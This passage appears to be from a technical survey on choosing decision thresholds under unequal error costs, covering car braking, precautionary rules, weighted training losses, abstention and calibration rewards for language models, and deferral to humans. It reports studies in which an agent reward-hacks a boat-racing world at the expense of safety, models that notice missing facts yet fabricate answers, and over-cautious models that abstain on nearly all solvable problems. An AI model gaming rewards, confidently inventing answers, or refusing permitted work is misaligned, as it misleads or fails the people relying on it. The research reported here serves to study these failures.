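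Wald's test also assigns the same penalty to every observation, but for a moving car the penalty grows with each one. Stopping from speed v within distance s takes a deceleration of v² / (2s). A car travelling at 20 metres per second (72 km/h) that first sees an object 60 metres ahead can stop by braking at 3.3 m/s², which is firm but manageable. If it waits a second before braking, the object is 40 metres away and the car needs 5 m/s², which is hard braking. After another second it needs 10 m/s², more than most cars can achieve even on a dry road. Waiting therefore makes reacting to a false alarm more dangerous and reacting to a real hazard less useful. Uber accepted this when it built a one-second delay before hard braking into its test cars.

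A deadline changes how much evidence the agent should demand. In *Sequential Hypothesis Testing Under Stochastic Deadlines*, Frazier and Yu (2007) showed that for many kinds of uncertain deadline, the best evidence threshold falls steadily over time. At the last moment when braking would still help, the car can no longer look again, so it has to go back to the two-action rule, using how bad each error would be at that moment.

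A larger penalty for delay can greatly lower the best threshold for raising an alarm. *Delay-Penalty Comparison for Sequential Testing and Quickest Detection in State-Dependent Diffusion Models* (2026) calculates this effect for an agent that watches a noisy signal for a change that may come at any time. When the penalty per unit of delay rose from 0.5 to 5, the best threshold fell from 17.4% to 1.1%.

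A coding agent can usually make more checks, because a hazard in a file does not get closer while the agent thinks. But checking still takes time. *Reward-Rate Maximization in Sequential Identification Under a Stochastic Deadline* (Dayanik and Yu, 2013) contrasts two ways to account for that time. Engineers typically minimise a weighted sum of the expected delay and the expected loss from a wrong decision, while psychologists often use models that maximise reward per unit of time. Maximising reward per unit of time may suit an agent with a queue of tasks, because a minute spent on one oddity delays every later task.

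### Uncertain costs and probabilities

There is no agreed figure for how many needless stops are as bad as one death, but a rough range may be enough. If a miss is between 100 and 10,000 times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold for reacting is a hazard probability between about 1% and 0.01%. Anywhere in that range, the agent should react to an object with a 5% chance of being a hazard and ignore one with a 0.001% chance. *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context* (Sunstein, 2024) suggests a similar method for regulators, called breakeven analysis. If a regulation costs $100 million and its benefits are somewhere between $150 million and $5 billion, it is worth having even if nobody can say how likely each benefit figure is.

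People who write down the costs can still make mistakes. Elkan criticises the cost table in a standard data set on German loan applicants, which assigns 1 to refusing a good customer and 5 to lending to a bad one. The 1 is profit the bank didn't make and the 5 is money it lost, so they are measured from different baselines. The table happens to give the right threshold for refusing a loan, but its totals are wrong. In Elkan's example, the results for two groups of four customers differ by 8 units, but the table gives a difference of 6. A developer who used such totals to compare agents tested on different roads might choose the wrong agent.

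Costs also vary between cases, and the agent may not know them when it has to act. Elkan's *How to deal with the case when one class is rare?* (2001) describes methods that learn to estimate both the costs and the probabilities from data. The formula also leaves out who bears each cost. Passengers are inconvenienced by needless stops, but a missed hazard may injure a pedestrian. A developer who thinks this difference matters has to give the pedestrian's injuries extra weight.

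Very rare disasters can make an average loss misleading. Suppose 99 misses in 100 each cause a loss of 100 units and the other causes a loss of 1,000,000. The average is about 10,100, so if a false alarm causes a loss of 50, the threshold for raising an alarm is a 0.5% chance of a hazard. But a developer with records of only 50 misses has a 61% chance of never having seen the disaster, and would then estimate the average loss at 100 and set the threshold at 33%. Even a developer who knows how bad the disaster is may get a threshold too low to use. If a miss is a million times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold is about one in a million, and a language model whose probability estimates come in steps of 5% cannot apply it.

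A fleet of cars running the same software can repeat one error thousands of times. Suppose 10,000 cars each pass a new type of lane divider every day in dense traffic, and each estimates a 0.1% chance that it is a hazard. A car considered alone should ignore the divider. If the dividers differed, the fleet would hit about ten hazards a day. If they are identical, there is a 99.9% chance of no collisions and a 0.1% chance of 10,000 in a day, unless someone intervenes. The average is ten collisions a day in both cases, so the formula gives the same threshold, but the harm might grow faster than the number of collisions, for instance if ambulances ran short.

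The same repetition makes checking far more valuable. A single car would lose 2 units by taking a second look and avoid an average loss of only 1, so the look is not worthwhile. If one look could answer the question for the whole fleet, it would avoid an average loss of 10,000 units a day.

The probabilities are least reliable for unfamiliar objects, because past records contain few things like them. According to the survey *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (2021), Chow's rule is not appropriate when a system estimates its confidence from data and the estimates are inexact. *Multiple Reject Thresholds* proposes a separate threshold for each class of object and reports better results on remote-sensing images. Separate thresholds can compensate for errors that are consistent within a class, but an object of an unknown kind has no class for which a threshold could be set.

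Small errors near the threshold do little damage. If an object in traffic has a 6% chance of being a hazard and the car estimates 4%, the car ignores it at an average loss of 60, compared with 47 for braking. With a larger error, such as an estimate of 1% when the true chance is 30%, ignoring the object leads to an average loss of 300, compared with 35 for braking.

Elkan gives a correction for one source of error, a change in the base rate. Writing b for the old base rate and b′ for the new one,

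new odds = old odds × [b′ / (1 − b′)] / [b / (1 − b)]

Suppose a developer trains an agent on examples, half of which are hazards, and the agent gives an object on the road a 99% chance of being a hazard. If only 1 in 10,000 unusual objects on that road is a hazard, the corrected probability is 0.98%. That is enough to justify braking on the empty road but not in traffic. The correction assumes that hazards and harmless things look the same as they did in training and only their proportions have changed. It does not help with an object unlike any in the training data. The developer could also train the agent to account for how bad each kind of error is, but Elkan recommends learning the probabilities first and weighing the errors afterwards.

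### Rules for the worst case

Some theorists recommend deciding without probabilities when nobody can estimate them. The economist Frank Knight called this uncertainty, to distinguish it from risk, where the probabilities are known. The best-known rule for deciding under uncertainty is maximin, which is to choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad. Sunstein retells an example from the philosopher Stephen Gardiner. One option leads to either $100 or being shot, and the other to either $50 or a slap on the wrist. Someone with no idea of the odds has good reason to take the second.

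Gardiner defends maximin only under certain conditions, which he adapted from John Rawls. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* lists them: there are no reliable probabilities, the decision-maker cares little about the gains that caution gives up, the rejected options could have unacceptable outcomes, and the threat is credible. Some decisions by software agents fit these conditions well. When a user says "the old stuff can go", archiving the files instead of deleting them sacrifices almost nothing and rules out the worst outcome. Steel, in *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle*, objects that many rules give the same answer as maximin in such easy cases, so these cases offer little guidance for harder ones. The expected-cost rule would also favour archiving unless the chance of destroying something valuable were tiny.

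Maximin leads to very large losses when it is applied to every object. Suppose a car meets a million unusual objects, of which 100 are hazards, and the losses are those for dense traffic. Ignoring all of them would lose 100,000 units. Under maximin, the car would look again at every object, because a second look never loses more than 2 units and ignoring a hazard loses 1,000. The total would be 2 million units. If the car couldn't look again, it would brake for every object and lose about 50 million.

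It can also fail to give any answer. Hard braking might kill a passenger if a lorry is close behind, so both options may have the same worst outcome. Sunstein (2003), in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle*, makes this objection to strong precautionary rules in general, calling them "literally paralyzing" because every option, including doing nothing, carries some risk. Requiring a minimum amount of evidence before a precaution applies does not solve this because, as Steel points out, evidence of the precaution's own dangers may meet the same minimum.

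Sun, Trautman and Murphey (2024), in *Human Robot Pacing Mismatch*, quote the original definition of the "freezing robot problem", in which "the planner decides that all forward paths are unsafe" and the robot stops or makes needless manoeuvres. This can happen when the robot's predictions of where each person might go are so cautious that together they block every path, as *Getting Robots Unfrozen and Unlost in Dense Pedestrian Crowds* (2018) describes. Sun and colleagues cite experiments in which performance became three times worse at crowd densities of 0.2 to 0.55 people per square metre, although freezing did not occur until 0.55. Even perfect predictions of each person's path would not solve the freezing problem if the planner ignored how people and robots make room for each other.

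Steel answers the objection that precaution leads to paralysis by requiring that a precaution pass the same test that justified it, and that the agent choose the least disruptive one that passes. An emergency stop in front of a lorry would fail because it could be as deadly as the hazard, while slowing down and looking again would usually pass. This approach keeps some of the caution of a worst-case rule, but it still requires judging which dangers are serious enough to count.

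Economists also objected to Rawls that only someone with an infinite aversion to risk would choose by maximin. Sunstein rejects this objection because it depends on probabilities that nobody has. But he thinks people are rarely completely ignorant of the probabilities and can usually place them within some range. That range is sometimes enough to choose an action. For example, if the chance of a hazard in traffic is between 0.5% and 20%, and a second look would settle the doubt, looking again has the lowest expected loss at every probability in that range.

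Suppose instead that the car has no time to look again, and the chance that the object is a hazard is somewhere between 0.1% and 6%. The average loss from ignoring the object could be as high as 60, while the loss from braking is at most 50, so under maximin the car would brake. An action's regret is how much its average loss exceeds that of the best action at the same probability, and minimax regret picks the action whose largest regret is smallest. At 6%, the loss is 60 from ignoring and 47 from braking, so the regret from ignoring is 13. At 0.1%, the loss is 50 from braking and 1 from ignoring, so the regret from braking is 49. Under minimax regret, the car would ignore the object.

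The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a dispute over which of these rules better expresses precaution. Chisholm and Clarke favour minimax regret because it counts the benefits lost through caution, while Hansson favours maximin because precaution means avoiding the worst outcome. For a car that meets thousands of harmless oddities, Chisholm and Clarke have the better argument, since needless braking also injures people. An agent can also use minimax regret to decide when to stop gathering evidence. *How to sample and when to stop sampling* (2022) derives such a rule for choosing between two treatments. The decision-maker stops once the average difference between the treatments, multiplied by the number of observations, passes a fixed limit, so a large difference ends sampling early.

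## Training with unequal penalties

When one kind of error does more harm than another, a developer can move the decision threshold after training or train the model with an asymmetric loss, which penalises the more harmful error more heavily. In a simple classifier, the two methods can produce the same decisions. Language models need more correction during training, because the usual rewards favour answering even when the model should hold back.

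### Weighting missed hazards

Most classifiers learn by minimising cross-entropy. If a network gives an object the probability q of being a hazard, its loss is −log q when the object is a hazard and −log(1 − q) when it is harmless. To make misses more expensive, the developer multiplies the loss on hazards by a weight w. For objects whose true probability of being a hazard is p, the average loss becomes

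−w · p · log q − (1 − p) · log(1 − q)

This is smallest where its slope is zero, which happens when wp / q = (1 − p) / (1 − q). The best output is therefore

q = wp / (wp + 1 − p)

With w = 1, the best output is p itself. With a larger weight, the output is higher than the true probability, and it passes 1/2 when wp is greater than 1 − p, or

p > 1 / (1 + w)

Applying a threshold of 1/2 to the weighted output gives the same decisions as training without a weight and applying a threshold of 1 / (1 + w) to the true probability. If w is the penalty for a miss divided by the penalty for a false alarm, the second threshold minimises the expected penalty. In dense traffic, where a miss was 20 times as bad as a needless stop, that threshold is 1/21, or 4.8%.

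A developer who trains with the weight w and also lowers the threshold counts the penalty for a miss twice. Applying a threshold of 1 / (1 + w) to the weighted output is equivalent to applying a threshold of 1 / (1 + w²) to the true probability. With a weight of 20, the threshold on the true probability is 1/401, or about 0.25%.

| True chance of a hazard | Output with w = 20 | Decision with a cut at 50% | Decision with a cut at 4.8% |
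|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 2.0% | Ignore | Ignore |
| 1% | 16.8% | Ignore | Brake |
| 10% | 69.0% | Brake | Brake |

In the middle row, the second cut makes the car brake for an object that it should ignore. A team can easily do this by accident if one engineer copies every hazard in the training data 20 times, which has the same effect as a weight of 20, and another later sets the low threshold. The weighted output also looks like a probability but isn't one, so anyone who needs the actual probability, perhaps to decide whether a second look is worthwhile, has to convert the output with p = q / (q + w(1 − q)).

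### When a weight and a threshold differ

The two methods match only if the network can learn the right output for every kind of object. Suppose three kinds of object are equally common, with hazard chances of 0.1%, 8% and 30%, and the network can give only two different outputs. Ordinary training would merge the first two kinds, because that increases the loss least, and would rate both at about 4%. With a threshold of 4.8%, the car would ignore both, although it should brake for the second. Lowering the threshold below 4% would make it brake for the first kind as well. Training with a weight of 20 would merge the second and third kinds, and the car would then decide correctly about all three. A weight can therefore help a limited network by changing which distinctions it learns.

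A weight is less dependable when there are few hazard examples. A large network can memorise a handful of hazards, which brings its loss on them close to zero, so multiplying that loss by 20 changes very little. The network may still fail on the next hazard. If one of the examples has the wrong label, the weight also magnifies that mistake. Lowering the threshold would not fix the network's poor estimates, so the developer needs more examples of hazards.

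When part of an agent predicts a quantity instead of a class, such as the damage a collision would do, a developer can train it with the pinball loss, which multiplies an underestimate by τ and an overestimate by 1 − τ. The best prediction is the value that the true quantity stays below with probability τ. Suppose hitting a type of object usually does 1 unit of damage but does 100 in one case out of five. A network trained with τ = 0.5 should predict 1, and one trained with τ = 0.9 should predict 100. Another option is the LINEX loss, exp(a·e) − a·e − 1 for an error e, which grows exponentially in one direction and only about linearly in the other.

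### Scoring a wrong answer below no answer

A language model has a similar choice when it is unsure of an answer or when a question leaves out something it needs. It can answer anyway, which amounts to ignoring the problem, or it can abstain, withholding an answer or action because of doubt. Most tests give one point for a right answer and none for anything else, so a guess with a 5% chance of being right earns 0.05 points on average, while "I don't know" earns nothing. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) reports that nine of ten popular benchmarks graded answers only as right or wrong, and argues that such grading encourages models to make things up.

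They propose stating a confidence target t in the instructions. A right answer scores 1, abstaining scores 0 and a wrong answer scores −t / (1 − t). If the model's answer has a chance c of being right, answering earns on average

c − (1 − c) · t / (1 − t) = (c − t) / (1 − t)

The expected score is positive only when the model's confidence c exceeds the target t, so the model should answer in that case and abstain otherwise. With a target of 75%, a wrong answer loses 3 points (the paper misprints this as 2). An answer with a 60% chance of being right would earn −0.6 points on average, and one with a 90% chance would earn 0.6.

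If λ is the penalty for a wrong answer, the model should abstain when its chance of being wrong is above 1 / (1 + λ). This rule has the same form as the one from the weighted loss, where the car should brake when the chance of a hazard is above 1 / (1 + w).

Telling a model about the penalty has had little effect by itself. *Honesty over Accuracy* (Mohamadi, Wang and Li, 2025) gave 11 leading models questions in mathematics, medicine and science, told them that a wrong answer would lose between 1 and 100 points, and allowed them to abstain. The models typically abstained on fewer than 1% of questions and got more than 10% wrong, and a larger penalty barely changed either figure. If a correct answer earns one point and a wrong one loses 100, a model that answers everything and is right 90% of the time averages −9.1 points per question, which is worse than never answering.

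### What reasoning training does to abstention

Developers commonly use reinforcement learning to train models to reason. The model tries responses, and training makes the highly rewarded ones more likely. The reward usually depends only on whether the final answer is right, and the training problems usually have answers. When both are true, abstaining never earns a reward, so the model gets little practice at it.

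Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) measured the effect with *AbstentionBench*, which draws on 20 datasets and contains more than 35,000 questions that a model should not answer outright. Some rest on a false premise, some have no known answer, and others omit a necessary fact. One asks how much prednisone to give a dog prescribed 5 mg per kilogram, without stating the dog's weight. A second language model judged whether each response was an abstention and agreed with human labels on 88% of a sample.

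The team compared two reasoning models, DeepSeek R1 Distill Llama 70B and s1.1, with the models they were built from. The reasoning versions abstained 24% less on average when they should have, even on mathematics and science questions. Letting s1.1 reason for longer made it more accurate on answerable questions but left its abstention unchanged or made it worse. The team also tested Tülu 3 after each stage of its training. Learning from example responses and human preferences mostly improved abstention, though not on questions that lacked context. The later stage, which rewarded correct answers, reduced abstention. Larger models were hardly better at abstaining than smaller ones. A prompt describing when to abstain helped without causing many unnecessary abstentions.

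Newer studies have found the same pattern. Tsvilodub, Höth and colleagues (2026), in *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models*, compared reasoning and non-reasoning versions of models from six families. The reasoning versions were worse at abstaining than at answering, while the non-reasoning versions were generally better at abstaining. *The Yes-Man Syndrome* (2026) tested models that plan a robot's actions and found that GPT 5.4 abstained less when it was set to reason more. Across six models, abstention was most common (41.3%) when an instruction referred to something missing, but the rate was only 2.6% when the reference was ambiguous.

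In many of these failures, the model has noticed the problem. Kirichenko and colleagues saw reasoning that expressed doubt but ended in a definite answer, and *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) likewise concluded that reasoning models internally recognise unsolvable problems but fail to abstain. Because these are dismissals, making the model better at spotting gaps would not be enough. Tsvilodub and colleagues found that models identified the missing information within about the first quarter of their reasoning. They then trained four small models with a reward that fell the longer the models reasoned past that point. Abstention on unanswerable questions rose by an average of 17.5 percentage points, according to the results section (the abstract gives 14.7%), and accuracy on answerable questions fell by 3 points.

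Li and Gu (2026), in *AbstentionOPSD*, produced a larger change with a single training example. The example asks for the price of a 36-minute payphone call that costs 20 cents a minute after the sixteenth minute, but doesn't give the rate for the first sixteen. Before training, even when the model Qwen3-4B noted in its reasoning that a fact was missing, it still invented an answer more than 40% of the time. Li and Gu instructed a copy of the model to abstain from unanswerable questions, then trained the original to respond as the copy would, but without the instruction. Ten updates raised correct abstention across seven benchmarks from 47.0% to 86.1%, compared with 74.8% from the instruction alone. Accuracy on answerable questions fell from 90.6% to 87.1%, and the model now wrongly abstained on 3.2% of them. Putting the missing rate back into the example removed the benefit, which shows that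 the benefit depended on the gap in the question. Since so little training was enough, the result suggests that the model could already recognise missing facts and mainly had to learn to act on them.

### Rewards that penalise wrong answers

Developers can also put the penalty for a wrong answer into the reward. Wei, Yang and colleagues (*TruthRL*, 2025) gave 1 for a right answer, 0 for abstaining and −1 for a wrong answer, which corresponds to a confidence target of 50%. They trained Llama 3.1 8B on factual questions with retrieved documents and compared it with the same model trained on a reward that treated abstentions as errors.

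| | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 48.8% | 43.5% | 7.7% |
| Abstaining counted as an error | 60.3% | 39.5% | 0.2% |
| Abstaining scored 0 | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% |

When abstentions scored 0, the model gave 3.7 fewer right answers per hundred questions and about 20 fewer wrong ones. It abstained on 84.5% of a set of hard questions that almost no method could answer. The model abstained on 33.7% of all questions when abstaining earned half a point, and on 15.4% when it lost half a point. Both changes lowered its overall score.

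Mohamadi and colleagues trained separate copies of a small model, Qwen3-1.7B, with six different penalties for wrong answers. The training used logic puzzles in which some characters always lie and the others always tell the truth. The copy trained with no penalty almost never abstained and got about 15% of puzzles wrong. The copies trained with penalties of 1, 2 and 5 got fewer than 2% wrong, and abstained on 5–10% of the easy puzzles and 60–95% of the hard ones.

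The tradeoff was less favourable on competition mathematics, which was tested with a larger model. With a penalty of 1, the model got 87.6% of problems right and 6.25% wrong. With a penalty of 10, it got only 2.75% wrong, but it abstained on 34% and got only about 63% right. The higher penalty therefore lost about 25 right answers per hundred problems to avoid 3.5 wrong ones. That is worthwhile only if a wrong answer does at least seven times as much harm as a right answer does good.

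### Learning to react to everything

With a penalty of 20, the puzzle model abstained on every puzzle. In theory it should still have answered when it was more than 95% sure, but a small model is seldom that reliable early in training, so abstaining would score higher than trying. Once the model always abstains, every reward is 0, and training gives it no information about which puzzles it could solve. The model trained with a penalty of 10 abstained on 97% of the easy puzzles at one point, but later on only 10%. Starting with a small penalty and raising it as the model improves might keep it from learning to always abstain, though Mohamadi and colleagues kept each model's penalty fixed.

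A model can also learn caution that suits its training questions but not other tasks. Wei and colleagues tested R-Tuning, an older method that samples 256 answers to each training question, then trains the model to say "I don't know" if all of them are wrong and to give the correct answer otherwise. After this training on factual questions, Llama 3.1 8B abstained on 91.3% of grade-school mathematics problems, and the share it solved fell from 83.0% to 2.4%. The model trained with Wei and colleagues' own reward abstained on 2.7% of the same problems and solved 84.6%. An agent with the caution R-Tuning produced would be like a car that stops for every object outside the city where it trained.

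### A penalty from the wrong setting

Even a well-trained model can do badly when the penalty for errors changes. Mohamadi and colleagues scored each puzzle model under all six penalties. The model trained without a penalty did best when errors had no penalty, with 0.837 points per puzzle, but scored −2.36 when each error lost 20 points. The model trained with a penalty of 10 scored 0.559 at that 20-point penalty. Similarly, the model from Wei and colleagues improved greatly at a penalty of 1, but at a penalty of 9 its 19.4% of wrong answers would bring its score down to about −1.2 per question.

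A developer would make the same mistake with a car by training it with a weight of 1,000, which suits an empty road, and then using it in dense traffic. The car would brake for objects with a 1% chance of being hazards, even though it should ignore them there. If the car's output is accurate, the developer can convert it back to a probability and apply a different threshold on each road. A language model trained only to answer or abstain gives no number to convert, so changing its penalty generally means retraining it.

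### Rewards for honest confidence

One solution is to train the model to state its confidence and let whoever uses the answer choose the threshold. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, developed a reward for this called RLCR. The model gives an answer and a confidence q, and receives

reward = y − (q − y)²

where y is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The second term is the Brier score. If the answer has a chance c of being right, the average reward is highest when q = c, and it then equals c². The model therefore gains by choosing the answer most likely to be right and by being honest about it. With an answer that has a 60% chance of being right, stating 60% earns 0.36 on average and stating 100% earns 0.20.

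Some other confidence scores would undermine this incentive. The logarithmic score adds log q to the reward for a right answer and log(1 − q) for a wrong one, so an honest answer with a 50% chance of being right earns −0.19 on average. A wrong answer given with zero confidence earns 0, so the model would do better by failing on purpose.

Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 questions that each need two paragraphs of evidence, after removing one or both paragraphs from two-thirds of the questions. Ordinary training on correctness gave 63.0% accuracy and a calibration error of 0.37, while RLCR gave 62.1% and 0.03. On six datasets unlike the training data, the calibration error was 0.40 before training, 0.46 after ordinary training and 0.21 after RLCR. That is a large improvement, but an agent whose stated confidence is off by 21 percentage points on average cannot use that confidence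 to apply a threshold of a few per cent. *RL-ARC* (2026), a later method, also uses the confidence that a model expresses while it is still reasoning.

The calibration reward is an average of the confidence-target rewards. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning*, rescaled the scoring rule of Kalai and colleagues so that a right answer earns 1, a wrong one −1 and an abstention 2t − 1, where t is the confidence target. This leaves the best decisions unchanged. If the model states a confidence q and the software gives its answer only when t is below q, then a right answer earns an average of 2q − q² over all targets from 0 to 1, and a wrong one earns −q², exactly as in RLCR. Training for honest confidence therefore prepares a model for every target at once, weighting them equally. A developer who cares mostly about very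 high targets can give those more weight in the average.

### One model for many targets

Wu and colleagues first tried a more direct approach, in which the prompt stated a random target and the reward used the matching penalty. The model learned to abstain more often, but about equally at every target, even when the target was zero and it should always have answered. They attributed this to the difficulty of learning so many targets together.

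He, He and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets*, found a simpler cause in the training method, GRPO. GRPO samples several responses to the same question, subtracts their average reward from each reward, and divides the result by the standard deviation. Suppose two of four responses are right and two are wrong. With a confidence target of 50% the rewards are 1, 1, −1 and −1, and with a target of 90% they are 1, 1, −9 and −9. After the subtraction and division, both sets become 1, 1, −1 and −1, so the larger penalty has no effect. The size of the penalty matters only if the same group contains right answers, wrong answers and abstentions, and such groups were rare.

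He and colleagues removed the division. Because large penalties could then dominate training, they also gradually reduced the rewards at high targets, scaling all three outcomes by the same factor to keep the best decision unchanged. As the target rose from 10% to 90%, their model based on Qwen3-4B increased its abstentions from about 19% to 49%. Its accuracy on the questions it answered rose from about 68% to 81%, still well short of the 90% target. A larger model came very close to its targets when the team pooled all the questions, but on a test of obscure facts its accuracy was on average 37 percentage points below the target. A developer therefore could not rely on the stated target for obscure facts, where a warning about doubt would be most useful.

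### Rare hazards and false warnings

Changing the penalty for missing a hazard has no effect if the hazard never appears in training. Suppose a car in dense traffic should brake for a certain kind of object because one in ten is a hazard, but it meets only five of them during training. There is a 59% chance that all five are harmless. If they are, the car is penalized for a false alarm whenever it brakes and nothing bad happens when it drives on, so it learns to ignore the object. Weighting hazards by 20 or 20,000 makes no difference because the training data contains none. Reasoning models trained almost entirely on solvable problems learn to answer everything for much the same reason.

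An agent that learns from warnings has a related problem when most of the warnings are false. In *Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals*, Gallego (2026) tested this with Claude Sonnet 4.6 in five small grid worlds. The agent could see its reward but not a second score that measured safety. After each dangerous step, it received a one-bit warning with no explanation. It played three rounds of three episodes and, after each round, wrote itself a short list of rules for the next. The model's weights never changed, so everything it learned was in those rules.

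With accurate warnings, the agent usually found safe behaviour within one or two rounds, but reflecting on reward alone could make it less safe. In a boat-racing world, it first went the right way round the track, then taught itself to collect points while going the wrong way, and its safety score fell from 20 to −10.

Gallego then added false warnings after harmless steps. When half of all harmless steps produced a false warning, the safety score fell by only 15% on average. It didn't fall at all in two of the worlds, because the danger was easy to tell apart from ordinary moves. In another world, a shortcut crossed a forbidden tile, and the visible reward included a penalty for this only when a supervisor was present. The score there fell by 59%, from 41 to 17, which is what agents typically scored without any warnings. That drop may be overstated, since the median score with accurate warnings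 was 25 in the main experiment. The 15% average also rests on very few runs, and the boat-racing agent did far worse with 5% false warnings than with 50%.

The agent coped with false warnings by learning to ignore some of them. One of its rules counted an action as dangerous only if the action had triggered a warning at the same place in at least two episodes. If an agent repeats a harmless action in three episodes, this rule wrongly flags the action less than 3% of the time when 10% of harmless steps produce false warnings, and half the time when 50% do. The rule also makes the agent ignore any real hazard it has met only once, which could be disastrous if the first encounter did serious damage.

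Gallego did not test missed warnings but expects them to be worse than false ones, because later episodes can show that a warning was false, while a missed warning makes a dangerous action look safe. The agent takes a hazard seriously only after two warnings, which would add to the problem. If the monitor missed half of all real dangers, an agent that met a hazard twice would have only a one-in-four chance of receiving both warnings.

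## Abstaining and handing the decision over

An agent that abstains can leave the case unresolved or escalate it, which means passing the decision to a person or another system. The recipient's errors, delays and limited time affect which cases are worth escalating.

### Acting only above a confidence level

In selective prediction, an agent decides a case only when its confidence passes a cut-off and abstains otherwise. *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks* (2017) measures such a system by two quantities:

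coverage = cases decided / all cases

selective risk = errors among the cases decided / cases decided

A higher cut-off reduces coverage, and it also reduces selective risk if more confident answers are right more often than less confident ones. The risk-coverage curve plots selective risk at each level of coverage. The table gives four points on the curve for a hypothetical agent that labels 1,000 tool outputs as harmless or hazardous. Twelve of the outputs are hazardous.

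| Confidence needed to act | Coverage | Errors | Selective risk | Misses among the errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 50 | 5.0% | 8 |
| 80% | 92% | 24 | 2.6% | 6 |
| 95% | 80% | 10 | 1.25% | 4 |
| 99% | 60% | 3 | 0.5% | 3 |

With the strictest cut-off, the risk falls tenfold but misses fall only from 8 to 3, because the agent was at least 99% sure that the three hazards it still missed were harmless. Selective risk gives misses and false alarms equal weight, so it is a poor measure when hazards are rare. Like raw accuracy, it favours an agent that ignores everything. Such an agent would have a risk of only 1.2% here at full coverage, compared with 5.0% for the agent in the table. A developer can avoid this problem by plotting the average loss instead, with a larger penalty for misses than for false alarms.

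*Knowing When Not to Answer* (2026) summarises the whole curve with the area under it, where lower is better, and also reports the risk at 80% and 90% coverage. The area includes cut-offs that a developer would never use, so the risk at the intended coverage is usually more informative. The 2017 paper instead starts from a target risk and uses labelled examples to choose which cases to decide, so that the risk stays within the target and coverage is as high as possible.

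None of these measures includes what happens to the cases the agent skips. An agent that skips 40% of its work can have a very low selective risk even if the people who take over that work do it badly.

### Learning when someone else would do better

Learning to defer includes the receiver's errors in the calculation. Chow's rule for declining a case assumes a fixed price for doing so, but a person may be excellent at some cases and poor at others. Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, add the agent's losses on the cases it keeps to the person's losses on the cases it hands over, and train the agent to minimise the total. If all errors are equally bad and asking is free, the best rule is to defer when

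chance that the agent's best answer is right ≤ chance that the person is right

An agent that is only 60% sure should therefore decide a case itself if the person would be right half the time. It should hand over a case it is 90% sure about if the person would be right 95% of the time, perhaps because the person knows something the agent cannot see, such as whether the user's old files are backed up.

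Mozannar and Sontag train a single network to do both jobs by adding "defer" to its list of classes. On each training example, the loss is

−log q(right answer) − [1 if the person was right, otherwise 0] × log q(defer)

where q is the network's softmax output. If the person is right with probability e, the loss is smallest when the output for each ordinary class is its true probability divided by 1 + e, and the output for "defer" is e / (1 + e). Take a file that is harmless with probability 70% and hazardous with probability 30%, and a person who is right 80% of the time. The best outputs are 39% for harmless, 17% for hazardous and 44% for "defer", so the network hands the file over.

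A simpler method is to train the classifier alone, estimate the person's accuracy separately and compare it with the classifier's. Mozannar and Sontag give an example in which this fails. The data contains two groups, the classifier can only separate classes with a straight line, and the person makes no errors on the larger group. A classifier trained alone is fitted to both groups and may fit neither. If it is trained together with the deferral rule, it can be fitted to the smaller group while the larger group is deferred to the person.

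When an agent decides whether to hand a possible hazard over to a person, it has to compare expected losses instead of accuracy. Suppose that in dense traffic a miss loses 1,000 units, a needless stop loses 50, and an object has a 3% chance of being a hazard. An agent that calls the object harmless is right 97% of the time. A person who catches 90% of hazards and wrongly flags 5% of harmless things is right only about 95% of the time, so a rule based on accuracy would keep the decision with the agent. But ignoring the object loses 30 units on average, while the person's errors lose about 5.4. The agent should therefore ask the person unless the delay loses more than about 25 units.

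The receiver can also be another model, or one of several people. *Mastering Multiple-Expert Routing* (2025) covers both cases, with a separate cost for each receiver. It includes a two-stage version that adds deferral to an already trained model, which suits language models because they are expensive to retrain. All these methods need past cases that record both the right answer and what the receiver decided, and in an open environment few of those records will involve hazards.

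### When the receiver is busy

A rule that considers each case alone can send reviewers more cases than they can handle. In *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints* (2024), a model screens applications for fraud and people review only the ones it flags. In the experiments, the model was set to flag either 5% or 15% of legitimate applications. Even the lower rate would produce about 500 reviews from 10,000 events that are nearly all harmless.

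Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues (2026), in *To Defer or Not to Defer?*, derive a rule that depends on the review queue. The system should defer a case to the reviewer when the expected loss from the language model's answer exceeds the loss from a review plus the extra delay it causes. Suppose the reviewer finishes one case every two rounds on average, and the losses are 4 units for a review, 1 for each round of waiting and 100 for a wrong answer. If no further cases arrive, a new case waits one extra round when the queue is empty and 21 when ten cases are ahead of it. The system should therefore defer cases with more than a 5% chance of error when the queue is empty, but only those above 25% when ten are waiting.

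The system also has to learn how reliable the model's confidence is, but it learns the right answer only for cases it defers to experts. If it treats a confidence level as safe too early, it stops deferring those cases and gets no more answers that could correct the mistake. Saketos and colleagues avoid this by using a cautious estimate of the model's accuracy, near the bottom of the range the evidence allows, so the system defers more at first. Their analysis assumes that the experts are always right, so it leaves out expert error as another reason to limit the queue.

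### A robot that asks when several options remain

An agent can also ask for help whenever it can't narrow its options to one. *Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) introduces KnowNo, a method for robots that use a language model to plan. In one example, a user asks a robot to put "the bowl" in the microwave when there is a plastic bowl and a metal one on the counter.

The language model first writes four possible next steps, and the software adds a fifth option, "an option not listed here". The model gives each of the five a probability. These probabilities may be badly calibrated, so the developer uses conformal prediction, a statistical method that sets a cut-off from past cases. The developer collects scenarios with known right answers and computes a score for each, which is 1 minus the probability the model gave the right option. With 400 scenarios and a target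 success rate of 85%, the basic version of the method uses the 341st smallest score as the cut-off. If that score is 0.8, the robot keeps every option with a probability of at least 20%. It acts if one option remains and otherwise asks a person to choose. For example, if the plastic bowl has 50% and the metal bowl 35%, both remain, so the robot asks.

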